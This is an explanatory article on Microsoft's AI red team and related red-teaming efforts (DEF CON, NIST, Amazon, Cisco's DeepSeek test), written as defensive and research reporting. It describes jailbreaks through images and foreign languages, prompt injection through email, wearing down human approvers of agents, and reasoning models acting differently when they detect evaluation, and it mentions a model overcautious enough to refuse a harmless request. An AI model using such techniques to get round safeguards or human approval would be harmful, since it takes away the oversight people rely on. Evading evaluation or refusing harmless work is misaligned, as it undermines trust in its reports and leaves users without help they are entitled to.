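# Lily Hay Newman's reporting on Microsoft's AI red team and on how companies attack their own AI

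## What did Newman report about Microsoft's AI red team, and how did the team begin?

Lily Hay Newman is a staff writer at the technology magazine WIRED who covers information security, digital privacy and hacking. She previously reported on technology for Slate, according to her biography on InfoconDB, a database of security conferences. In August 2023, WIRED published "Microsoft's AI Red Team Has Already Made the Case for Itself", her profile of a group inside Microsoft that attacks the company's own AI products. The description of Newman's articles here is based on independent accounts of them, not on WIRED's own text.

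A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. AI red-teaming means probing an AI model or product for security flaws and for harmful or false output. Microsoft's team started with security flaws and took on harmful output later.

### From war games to software

In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a Microsoft feature from July 2024, Ray traces the term "red team" to Cold War simulations in which the US Defense Department had red teams play the Soviets and blue teams play the United States and its allies. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for people who play the intruder on a network. The hosts of a 2021 Microsoft podcast, *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, gave much the same account, so both versions come from the company itself.

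Microsoft's AI red team grew out of the work of an ordinary red team that the company had for its cloud services years earlier. In *Red Teaming*, a 2014 post, Microsoft presented that earlier team as part of a strategy it called "Assume Breach", which means planning as if an intruder were already inside.

### What the profile contains

The fullest open account of Newman's profile is Whitney Grace's short commentary for ArnoldIT, *Microsoft Wants to Help Improve Security* (2023). Grace reports that Microsoft has had a team learning to attack its AI platforms since 2018, and that it includes social engineers (people skilled at tricking others into giving them access), cybersecurity engineers and machine-learning experts. The team shares its findings with Microsoft and the rest of the industry.

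Newman mainly quotes Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, the team's founder, whose title at Microsoft is "Data Cowboy". He told her that people asked at the start what the team would do that was fundamentally different, and why Microsoft needed an AI red team. He answered that a security mindset alone "may not be sufficient", and that the team also had to look for what he calls responsible AI failures. He described covering both security and responsible AI failures as "the holy grail of AI red teaming".

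A security failure is a flaw that lets someone steal data, gain access or disrupt a service. A responsible-AI failure is output that is harmful, biased or ungrounded (not supported by the source material), whether or not anyone attacked the system. For example, a chatbot might answer an innocent question with an ugly stereotype, which network security would not prevent.

Grace adds that the team took time to arrive at this double mission, and that its early work was on more traditional security tools. Grace opens the commentary by complaining that hackers crack new Microsoft code as soon as it comes out, but disputes nothing that the profile reports about the team.

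Microsoft published its own post about the team on 7 August 2023, and it closely matches Newman's profile. Both say that the team was founded in 2018, draws staff from several disciplines, and covers both security and responsible AI. Microsoft's post gives more detail on the early tools and says the testing helped shape Bing Chat, the company's search chatbot, before release. According to Grace, the profile adds the founder's memory of having to justify the team's existence, a detail companies don't usually include in their own announcements.

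This agreement should not count for much, because the same organisation is behind both accounts and they appeared in the same month.

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams*, a report on the post, noted that Google had introduced its own AI red team only a few weeks earlier, so large companies at the time wanted people to know about such work.

A profile written in those conditions can establish that the team exists, who runs it and what its founder thinks it is for, and it puts those statements on record in a magazine that Microsoft does not control. Readers would need internal records, or outsiders repeating the tests, to know how many serious flaws the team found, how often product groups fixed them, or whether the products became safer. As far as Grace's account goes, the headline's claim that the team has made its case rests on its founder's word.

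### The team before chatbots

Documents from 2020 and 2021, written before the 2023 account, confirm the team's work but not quite its name. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) credits an "Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning team" with routinely assessing the company's important machine-learning systems (Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform). In Microsoft's podcast *Unpacking the New ML Threat Matrix* (2021), Siva Kumar described two colleagues in that group who attacked Microsoft's own systems. One of them, Will Pearce, had the title of AI red team lead by that spring.

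Sources also differ on the founding date, though 2018 has the better support. Microsoft's official accounts and Siva Kumar both give 2018. But ABES, the Brazilian software association, published a nearly identical version of Ray's feature with 2019 in place of 2018, and CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) also gives 2019. Neither explains the difference.

The group's first big public product was the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft released in October 2020 with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Eleven other organisations contributed, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. The matrix borrowed the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of what intruders do on ordinary networks. Each column is a tactic, meaning a goal of the attacker, and lists techniques for achieving it. Siva Kumar gave the example of an attacker who wants a first foothold and can either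 send a phishing email to a machine-learning engineer or hide a back door in a ready-made model that engineers download. Microsoft and MITRE included only techniques they had judged effective against systems in real use.

The same type of attack recurred in their case studies. The attacker sends a model many inputs, records the answers, and trains a copy on those pairs. The attacker then searches offline for inputs that fool the copy and tries them on the real system. Before joining Microsoft, Pearce and his collaborators had copied a spam filter this way. The filter was leaking its scores in email headers, so they sent it a large public collection of emails from the bankrupt company Enron, collected the scores, and trained a local model to mimic it. They could then work out which words the filter treated as good or bad.

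Microsoft justified the matrix with a survey of 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. It also reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial systems over four years. But in 2021 Pearce told the company's podcast that machine learning was "not really on the radar of attackers" and that widespread abuse had yet to appear. Both statements can be true, since a notable increase from almost nothing is still small. However, someone who had read only the announcement would have been more alarmed than Pearce, who was attacking these systems himself.

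Counterfit came next. It began as Pearce's own collection of scripts, one for each attack, and he got tired of writing them. He came from conventional network hacking, where a tester runs many attacks from a single command line. He wanted the same for models that handled text, images, audio or tables of numbers, so he wrapped existing attack libraries into one program. Microsoft said at the release that its red team routinely used the tool against the company's own live AI services. The company's August 2023 post dated Counterfit to 2020, but an employee posting as JasonCohen1892 (2021), in *New Blog Post*, announced the release on 3 May 2021, and a later Microsoft timeline also gave 2021.

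Pearce's interview also gives the best description of how the early team worked. Sometimes he approached a product group, agreed rules of engagement and ran a formal project. At other times he browsed the Azure website, set up a product as any customer could, attacked it and sent its makers a report. Persuading them was often the hard part. A conventional red team can show that it took control of a network or copied a database full of personal details, but Pearce called making a classifier mistake a dog for a cat "a harder sell". Expense claims made a better demonstration. If a claimant changes one digit on a receipt, so that $20 becomes $30, and the software accepts it, the claimant gains $10.

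In December 2021, Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) introduced a risk assessment framework. The framework lists threats and defences for each stage of an AI system's life, from data collection to deployment, and includes plans for backup and recovery. An organisation can use it to compare its current defences with the recommended ones and track the gaps. Microsoft argued that concentrating on academic attacks against the model "oversimplifies the problem in practice", because an attacker may find an easier way in through the systems around it. By then the threat matrix had become MITRE ATLAS, which MITRE maintains.

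An exercise against an internal Azure service shows that argument in practice. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, summarises it from an ATLAS case study. The red team set out to disrupt the service, using ordinary intrusion steps such as finding a valid account and taking data out. It also prepared inputs that would fool a model and tried them offline and then online. A tester who knew only networks would have missed the machine learning steps, while a data scientist might never have got past the intrusion. AVID titles the entry a "service disruption" but describes only the team's intention, so the entry is weak evidence of how much damage the team did. The 2023 date is for the database entry, not the exercise.

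### Why GPT-4 made the team start again

Nearly all of this early work concerned security failures. That changed when the team got access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, before the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, Siva Kumar writes that the team's tools, taxonomy of failures and processes suddenly "did not work". The team had to rethink what counted as an attack on an AI system, who the attacker might be and what damage could follow.

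The older tools help explain why. By the end of 2021, Counterfit covered four kinds of attack: fooling a model, copying it, reconstructing its training data, and inferring facts about that data. The tester usually knows at once whether an attack has worked, because the spam gets through or the model labels a dog as a cat. A model that writes free text on any subject has no single right answer to check against, so someone has to judge whether a reply is dangerous, and that may take a specialist. Siva Kumar's examples include a distressed user who gets bad medical advice from an AI assistant and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

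Besides the skilled hackers and hostile states it had already been imagining, the team now also had to imagine children with what Siva Kumar calls "a creative potty mouth" and adults with bad intentions and little technical skill, since anyone who can type a sentence can try to misuse a chatbot.

His phrase "start all over again" is perhaps a little strong. Pearce had said in 2021 that the team could make language models produce racist remarks, and that people could extract personal information from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. So the team had already met both problems on a smaller scale. GPT-4 seems to have turned that work from a sideline into half the team's job. The old skills were still valuable, and Siva Kumar writes in the same column that "traditional security exploits still rule".

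While Siva Kumar was assembling security experts, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers from across Microsoft who studied whether generative AI could cause harm through deliberate misuse or through faults its makers had overlooked. Ray reports that the two groups joined forces and added, among others, a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. In July 2026, Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) presented the External Red Team Alliance, through which Microsoft works with universities, independent researchers and regional experts to find new risks.

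## How does the team test an AI product?

In January 2025 the team published a white paper on its tests of generative AI, which is still the fullest public description of its methods. By October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products in more than 80 operations. Of these products, 45% were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants), according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. About three-quarters were therefore products built around a model. A model alone can only produce text or images, but a product might also read a customer's email or run code, so the testers have more to check.

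### From the possible harm to the fix

The testers begin an operation by asking what the product can do, who will use it and what serious harm could result, then work backwards to how someone might cause that harm. The same language model can help a novelist or summarise patients' records, and an invented detail that is harmless in a story could hurt a patient. A tester who began with a favourite attack might break both products without noticing that only the medical failure matters.

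The model's abilities also affect which attacks are worth trying. Siva Kumar writes in his SC Media column that one surprise of the job is that smaller models are typically safer. The white paper suggests this is because larger models are better at following instructions, including harmful ones that an attacker has disguised. A small model may not understand the disguised request at all.

Next the testers choose whom to imitate. Ray mentions a teenager pulling a prank and a known adversary trying to steal data. The testers also imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Team members speak 17 languages between them, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu, which helps them spot threats that an English speaker would miss.

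The team describes each finding under five headings. One example in the white paper is an assistant that summarises email. An attacker can target it by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads so that the model follows them.

| Heading | What the team records | The email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | An assistant that can read a user's inbox |
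| Actor | The person the team imitates | A scammer who can send the user an email |
| Tactics | The steps the actor takes | Hiding instructions in the email |
| Weakness | What lets those steps work | The model treats text in an email as a command |
| Impact | The harm that follows | Private information leaves the inbox |

Separating a weakness from its impact is useful because one weakness can lead to several kinds of harm. The weakness that makes an assistant leak a password might also make it delete a file. A product group that blocked only the leak would leave the weakness in place.

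The red team finds failures and leaves the repairs to others. Tori Westerhoff, who leads the team's operations, compared the team to "an indicator light" in an interview for Microsoft Research's 2025 podcast series *AI Testing and Evaluation*. Other groups diagnose the problem fully, and product developers and platform security staff fix it. According to Ray, findings in 2024 went first to a Responsible AI Measurement Team, which judged how serious each problem was, and then to the people who would deal with it. This leaves the red team free to look for the next failure, but it also means that the testers don't decide what gets fixed.

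### GPT-4 and Bing Chat

Bing Chat is an example of a large product the team has tested. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body that includes Microsoft, published the company's account of the testing as one of several case studies.

Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and expected its own teams to want it in their products. The company brought together more than 20 of its specialists, with backgrounds in law, policy, engineering, AI research, security and responsible AI. They tested the raw model, without any Microsoft safeguards, for as many kinds of failure as they could find. They also gave a few national security specialists access to the model and interviewed them about the risks in their field.

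The second round began as Bing Chat took shape. More than 50 specialists now tested the product with its safeguards in place. Each week they focused on the features and risks that seemed most pressing, recorded the results and took them to the teams responsible for measuring and reducing the problems. They had a list of risks from the raw model, but they also found new ones and changed their priorities to investigate them.

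Microsoft concluded that it needed to test both the raw model and the product. Testing the raw model showed the team what to watch for later, but many risks appear only in the product because they depend on what it is for and what its makers have connected to it.

OpenAI ran its own tests of GPT-4 in the same period. According to the Frontier Model Forum, starting in August 2022 it recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields such as chemistry, law, education and nuclear risk. They tested early versions of the model, then versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI reduced many of the risks they found but acknowledged that some remained.

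Microsoft's account of Bing Chat gives the number of testers but not the number of failures, so readers can't tell how serious the late discoveries were or how many problems remained at release. Some early users got hostile replies from Bing Chat after it came out in February 2023, so the weekly rounds had clearly not dealt with everything.

### Five cases from the white paper

The five case studies in the white paper are shorter, but they cover very different kinds of failure.

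In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts images as well as text. The testers played an attacker who wanted dangerous instructions and looked for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. The model refused the request in text but complied when the testers put it in an image. Its safety training had apparently covered text better than images.

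In another test, the team wanted to know whether a scammer could automate fraud. The testers jailbroke a language model so that it would try to talk people into a scam, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting system could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. This proves that someone could build such a system, but a demonstration can't measure how many people would fall for it.

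The testers also posed as distressed users and exchanged several messages with a chatbot. The danger in this scenario was that the chatbot would answer a vulnerable person badly, even with no attacker involved. Judging its replies takes some knowledge of psychology.

The gender-bias test of an image generator also involved no attacker. The team wrote prompts about people without giving their gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. It generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand. It recorded the impact as images that could reinforce gender stereotypes. Fifty images are enough to reveal a strong imbalance but not a slight one. If half of them show a woman as the boss, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

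The remaining case was a conventional security failure. A product that used generative AI to process videos relied on an outdated software component, and an attacker could upload a malicious file that made the server send requests inside the company's network. A tester who only typed prompts into the product would not have found this.

The team chose these cases to illustrate its lessons, so they are no guide to how common each type of failure is.

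### Why one attempt is not enough

The image test needed many tries per prompt because a generative model can respond differently to the same input. In conventional software, repeating an attack usually gives similar results. Microsoft explained in February 2024 that generative AI is less predictable because the model's output varies, the software around it may call different plugins from one run to the next, and a small change in wording can change the answer.

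Suppose that a prompt makes a model fail 2% of the time. Someone who tries it once will most likely see nothing wrong. If each try is independent, the chance that 50 tries all come out clean is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

So a tester who makes 50 attempts still has about a one-in-three chance of missing the problem. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the tester needs to make 149 attempts.

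The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from a clean result. Suppose that all 50 tries come out clean, and call the true failure rate p. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, solves

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 5.8%. The tester can rule out a failure rate of 10%, but not one of 5%. Ruling out anything above 0.1% would take almost 3,000 clean tries, and even a prompt that fails only 0.1% of the time would fail about a thousand times if people used it a million times.

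All this applies to a single prompt with fixed wording. An attacker who gets a refusal will rephrase and try again, so a low failure rate on one wording is not much reassurance about other wordings.

### What PyRIT does and what people do

To avoid typing a request 3,000 times, the team uses PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), an open-source tool that automates attacks on generative AI and scores the results. Like Counterfit before it, PyRIT began as a collection of one-off scripts. The scripts date from 2022, and Microsoft released PyRIT in February 2024.

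A tester tells PyRIT which system to attack and supplies a first set of harmful prompts. A language model then writes more prompts like them. PyRIT sends them to the target and scores the answers, either with a conventional classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or by having a language model judge them. It can stop there, which is quick, or use each score to decide what to send next and continue the conversation until it reaches the tester's goal, which is slower but closer to what a persistent person would do. It saves the exchanges for the team to study.

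Google DeepMind had already used one language model to attack another, a chatbot version of its Gopher model, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. PyRIT made the approach available as a general tool. Microsoft says that in one exercise on a Copilot, the team chose a type of harm, generated several thousand prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. This saves a lot of labour, but it doesn't show what share of the Copilot's failures the prompts uncovered.

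Microsoft has since built PyRIT into an AI Red Teaming Agent on Foundry, its developer platform, with more than 20 attack strategies. Customers can use it to run a version of these tests on their own models and agents.

People still decide which harms to look for and how. Microsoft also keeps manual probing because people can find blind spots that nobody thought to have the tool check. Specialists still make many of the judgements. The white paper adds that testers see a great deal of disturbing material and may need mental health support.

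Automated scoring is probably the weakest part of the process. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* says the company's own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in tests where one AI system judges another. PyRIT offers that kind of judge. If the judge makes a systematic error, running thousands more prompts will only repeat it, so someone has to read a sample of the answers.

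### How this differs from a safety benchmark

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions given to every model, so researchers can compare models' scores on harms they have already defined. Red-teaming results can't be compared this way because the testers change their approach as they learn, and one product may get more time or more inventive testers than another. A product with 30 known failures could be safer than one with 10 if the team tested it much more thoroughly.

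Red-teaming is useful because it can find harms that no benchmark covers yet. A list of written questions would hardly have shown what happens when someone gives a jailbroken model a voice and has it call people. Benchmarks can also miss context, for example by scoring a model's medical answers without accounting for a frightened user reading them alone at night.

Microsoft used the examples from the weekly Bing Chat rounds to seed larger sets of test questions, which it then used to measure the problems at scale. A red team can show that a failure is possible, but someone then has to find out how often it happens and whether a fix has made it rarer.

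Neither kind of test necessarily shows how a model will behave in ordinary use. Microsoft also says its researchers found that reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. They were more likely to comply with harmful requests framed as hypothetical or free of consequences. A model that detects a test could therefore seem more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, or perhaps, in other cases, safer.

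### What the team tests now

The team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, which Microsoft describes as a 1.5-fold increase on the year before. If that means 1.5 times as many, the team ran roughly 67 in 2024. Most of the 80-odd operations reported in the white paper for 2021 to October 2024 would then fall in the last ten months of that period. The work may have grown that fast, or Microsoft may have counted operations differently in the two documents.

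The red team can test only some of Microsoft's AI products. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The red team takes the new and high-impact ones, product groups run their own assessments, and a central programme measures known risks. Siva Kumar writes in SC Media that his team has tested every flagship model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, every flagship Copilot and every release of Phi, the company's family of small models. This is consistent with the team testing only some products, since most of the 2,500 were presumably not flagships.

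Testers now also check whether the most capable models, often called frontier models, could help someone do serious damage. Westerhoff's job includes these tests of dangerous capabilities. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff model the risks of each high-risk capability the company tracks and use the results to guide red-teaming. This version covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system. In July 2026, Siva Kumar also listed misuse, harms in different languages and alignment failures, where a model acts against its makers' intentions.

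AI agents, which use other software to carry out tasks in several steps, have changed the work again. In April 2025, the team published a list of ways agents can fail, based largely on interviews and predictions. It then spent a year attacking agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven types of failure to the list and reports that the tests confirmed some of the predictions and disproved others. Testers now have to follow a task from start to finish, because an agent's steps can each look harmless but cause harm together.

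The team most consistently exploited the step where a person is supposed to approve the agent's actions. Sometimes the testers wore people down with approval requests until they stopped reading them. In other cases, they split a harmful action into pieces too small to need a review.

That finding bears on Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send email and manage calendars for office workers. Microsoft made it generally available in June 2026. Microsoft says the red team helped identify Cowork's main risks, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers then ran their own tests and added safeguards. Cowork can access only what its user can already open, and it flags suspected injections. It also has to ask before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but gives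 no figures and doesn't say what it was comparing Cowork with. The limit on access should hold even if the user is careless, but the approval step depends on the user reading the request.

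## What else has Newman reported on the testing of companies' AI?

Newman has written at least two more WIRED articles on this kind of testing. "The US Government Wants You—Yes, You—to Hunt Down Generative AI Flaws", from 21 August 2024, is about a public contest in which volunteers try to break AI models. The other, from November 2025, is about an Amazon system in which AI agents attack and defend the company's own computers. Microsoft, by contrast, mostly used employees as testers.

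### The DEF CON exercise of 2023

Newman's article opens with the contest's predecessor. In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, spent three days attacking chatbots. The organisers were Humane Intelligence (a nonprofit led by the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury), SeedAI and the conference's AI Village. Their report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*, calls it the first public red-teaming event for closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's servers.

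Nine AI developers took part, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. Participants picked challenges from a list, such as getting a model to invent a law, claim to be sentient or reveal a stored credit card number. They submitted their results for points on a leaderboard. The organisers hid the models' names, but participants soon noticed that some were much easier to break than others. At least one model had few or no safeguards.

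Most of the attacks needed no code. A security consultant asked one model for all the 16-digit numbers it had, and the model replied that there were too many. He then asked only for those starting with 4147 and got what looked like a set of Visa card numbers. A student told KQED that he had told the chatbot his name was the credit card number on file, then asked it what his name was. An 11-year-old got detailed directions to a volcano that doesn't exist. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who finished in the top ten, found that the models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English.

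Scoring was harder. In one challenge, participants had to make a model say that some people are worth less than others, and one participant got it to say that doctors have more value than other professions. Some judges thought the model was only describing the profession's value to society. Chowdhury, who was also judging, thought the model had failed, because "who gets to be a doctor is not decided randomly".

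Published attendance figures differ by almost a factor of two. TIME gives "some 4,000 hackers", CyberScoop about 2,200 and KQED more than 2,000. A figure of about 2,200 is much more likely, because CyberScoop was reporting from the event and KQED's figure is consistent with it, while TIME gives its round number without a source in the introduction to an interview.

The organisers had planned to test image generators. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* explains that they switched to text because disturbing images affect people more. Text had its own risks, and at one trial event a model produced a long, detailed story about kidnapping a child.

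The companies were attracted by the number and variety of testers. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that a company can't do red-teaming on that scale internally. But the companies joined only after the White House persuaded them, and Sven Cattell, the AI Village's founder, called the agreements with them "more constraining than I'd like". CyberScoop expected the final report to leave out comparisons between the companies' models. The organisers planned to give researchers the data, but customers choosing a chatbot would still not learn which one had no safeguards.

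### The NIST contest

For the 2024 contest, Humane Intelligence worked with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* reported that anyone in the United States could sign up for the online qualifying round until 9 September. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, reports that 457 people enrolled. Participants only had to be US residents and at least 18 years old.

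The qualifier was part of a NIST pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Participants attacked three language models in three settings: a television guide that must not reveal spoilers, a meal planner and a travel adviser. NIST suggested asking for recipes containing an ingredient the user had said they were allergic to, or for information about fictional landmarks. NIST meant these tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks. It's also easier to agree on whether a model has given away an ending than on whether it has insulted people who aren't doctors.

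NIST planned to have trained assessors review the exchanges and to share all the data with the pilot's participants. The agency's report on the pilot, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes seven applications from five organisations and covers red-teaming, tests of the models alone and trials in realistic use. In its published analysis of this part of the contest, NIST (2025) combined the assessors' judgements with the testers' own impressions.

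The final took place in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October 2024, during CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Kennedy and colleagues write that the organisers chose the testers from the 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. Four owners volunteered the targets. The testers tried to produce failures in six categories of risk, and also assessed whether NIST's list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, was a useful guide for such work.

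One finalist, a humanities PhD, describes the event in *Red Teaming 2*, a post on a Williams College website. The testers worked together on four systems, including ordinary chat, a tool that answered questions from documents and a generator of video avatars. Engineers from Microsoft and Meta also attended. The finalist was struck that plain language could often get round the safeguards, which meant developers now had to worry about people with rhetorical rather than technical skill. The finalist puts the number of qualifier participants at over 500, but the organisers' 457 is the better figure. The post doesn't explain how the attacks were judged.

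The results came out through the press. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the testers found 139 new ways around the safeguards. They attacked Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's avatar generator and a security system from Robust Intelligence. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to use.

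Outsiders can't check the figure of 139 because the full report never came out. The finalist confirms this in a later post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and hints that the change of government in January 2025 was the reason. The Decoder, summarising an August 2025 WIRED story whose writer it doesn't name, says several people familiar with the matter gave the same explanation. But a former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too, so the new administration may not be the only reason. NIST declined to comment. Without the report, readers can't tell how different two attacks had to be to count separately, or whether anyone repeated them.

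### How judges decide that a model has failed

A contestant's account of a different event, at DEF CON in August 2024, explains judging much better. The contestant works at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and won the prize for best single submission. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with a second model as its guardrail. Contestants had to find flaws missing from the model card, a public description of what the model does well and badly.

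That made a single bad answer weak evidence. The card might state, for example, that the model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the model would still fail to refuse two or more of 20 such questions about 26% of the time. It would fail to refuse ten or more of 100 only about 3% of the time, so that result would be much stronger evidence against the card. For the highest tier of prizes, the judges asked for hundreds of samples.

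The contestant began with an ordinary jailbreak. The model refused to explain how to use Botox in a terrorist attack, but complied when the request was in Japanese and asked for the steps as a Python program and the final answer in Korean. The contestant earned a bounty for this. The next day the organisers restricted submissions to English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. The rule was understandable, but it excluded the kind of failure that Haupt had found in German and that the Arlington testers later found in four other languages.

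In the winning entry, the contestant posed as a lawyer and asked for summaries of laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and the model made up the summaries. The judges sent the first version back because it had only eight prompts and they wanted 20 different ones. The entry led to a new warning on the public model card that the model may give professional advice by accident and can't replace a qualified professional. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) calls this contest "less flashy and more procedural" than the one in 2023.

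### Amazon's automated attackers

*Amazon unveils its Autonomous Threat Analysis system*, a Ben's Bites newsletter entry, credits Newman with WIRED's article about Amazon's system. The system, known as ATA, came out of an internal hackathon in 2024. SiliconANGLE (2025), summarising the WIRED article, explains that one group of AI agents looks for security flaws and another works out how to deal with them. Amazon says ATA can test more than 200 hacking methods in 90 minutes.

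In this case, AI tests Amazon's infrastructure rather than being tested itself. The system looks only for conventional security failures.

Amazon also described the system on its own blog, according to Techzine's *Amazon deploys specialized AI agents against cyber threats*. ZenML's *AI-Powered Autonomous Threat Analysis for Cybersecurity at Scale* (2025) summarises Amazon's figures. The agents work in isolated test environments, where the attackers imitate known techniques and the defenders write better detection rules. In one example, the agents produced 37 variants of a reverse shell, a program that makes a hijacked computer connect to the attacker and wait for commands. A testing cycle takes about four hours, which Amazon calls a 96% reduction. That implies a cycle used to take about 100 hours. People still oversee what goes into live use.

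Amazon reports perfect precision (every alarm was a real attack) and perfect recall (every attack set off an alarm) for the improved rules. Only Amazon can rerun the test. If the test used only the 37 variants, the rules could score perfectly and still miss a few per cent of such attacks. The larger problem is that the attacks came from Amazon's own agents, and a human intruder may try something the agents did not.

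### An outside test of DeepSeek

Neither article covers outside researchers who choose their own target, so a comparison of testers needs a case from elsewhere. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania tested R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They didn't need DeepSeek's help because it had released the model for anyone to run.

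The researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a safety benchmark of 400 harmful behaviours, and ran a program that searched for a jailbreak for each. They set the model to give its most predictable answers, so that others could repeat the attacks, and had people check the automatic scoring. Cisco reports that the program succeeded on all 50 prompts, for less than $50 in total. According to SecurityWeek, attacks succeeded on 26% of the prompts with OpenAI's o1 and on between 36% and 96% with the other models.

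The difference between R1 and o1 is far too large to be chance, but R1 and the model at 96% differ by only two prompts out of 50, which means very little. Cisco also suggests that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have damaged the model's safety. The test can't confirm this because it measured only the finished model, not versions trained in different ways. Cisco sells protection for AI systems and recommends such products in the same post, which is a reason to be cautious about its interpretation, though not necessarily about its count.

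A 100% success rate means that the program found some wording that worked for each harmful question, not that the model will answer such questions however they are worded. In a newer test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the research organisation FAR.AI describes in *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98–100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

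### What difference the tester makes

Software is by far the cheapest way to test AI models. Cisco paid about a dollar per prompt, while the DEF CON exercise needed a hall full of people for three days. Other companies besides Microsoft also use software to test their own models. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that automatically attacks language models to find their weaknesses. But Cisco's program worked from a list of harms that people had already written, while participants in the public contests drew on their own backgrounds and knowledge to try things like Telugu or a Nevada food truck.

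Company staff can test a product before its release and take their findings straight to its developers, while volunteers can test only what companies agree to lend them. NIST has continued to hold contests despite this limit. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran a later one for AI agents with the security company Gray Swan and others, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on it.

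Using outside testers does not guarantee that the results become public. The Arlington testers came from an open competition, but the organisers and their government partner controlled the report. Cisco could publish its DeepSeek results without asking anyone. Humane Intelligence's late 2024 contest with Singapore's government, on bias in nine countries and languages, did better than Arlington at making results public. Kennedy and colleagues say it produced data for new benchmarks, which the government is pursuing.

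## How do outside experts judge companies' testing of their own AI?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six public cases of red-teaming, including Bing Chat and the DEF CON exercise, and 104 research papers for *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, a 2024 paper from Carnegie Mellon University. Security theatre means measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. In all six cases, red-teaming had found harmful behaviour that other tests seemed to have missed, so the researchers don't want companies to stop. But they object when companies and governments present it as a cure for every risk.

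### One word for many activities

Part of their evidence is how little the papers' methods had in common. In 20 of the papers, people wrote and judged prompts by hand, and in another 42 they did so with AI's help. Fourteen used a program that kept altering a prompt until the model failed, and 28 targeted a particular weakness, such as a model's poor handling of less common languages. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find flaws, which would cover all of these methods and many others.

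Companies still use the term "red teaming" differently. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) uses it only for stress tests of particular safeguards and puts experts' open-ended probing under another heading. Microsoft called its early work on raw GPT-4 red teaming, although the model had none of Microsoft's safeguards. Feffer and colleagues thought some of that work was closer to exploring what the model could do. A customer who reads that both companies red-team their models can't assume they do the same thing.

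Testers also disagree on what counts as a failure. Of the 104 papers, 69 studied only harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 studied only harms that nobody defends, such as leaking private data. The answer about doctors that split the DEF CON judges is one of the disputed harms. Two teams could attack the same model equally well and report different numbers of failures because they define failure differently. Training a model to avoid disputed harms can also make it too cautious, and one model trained this way refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

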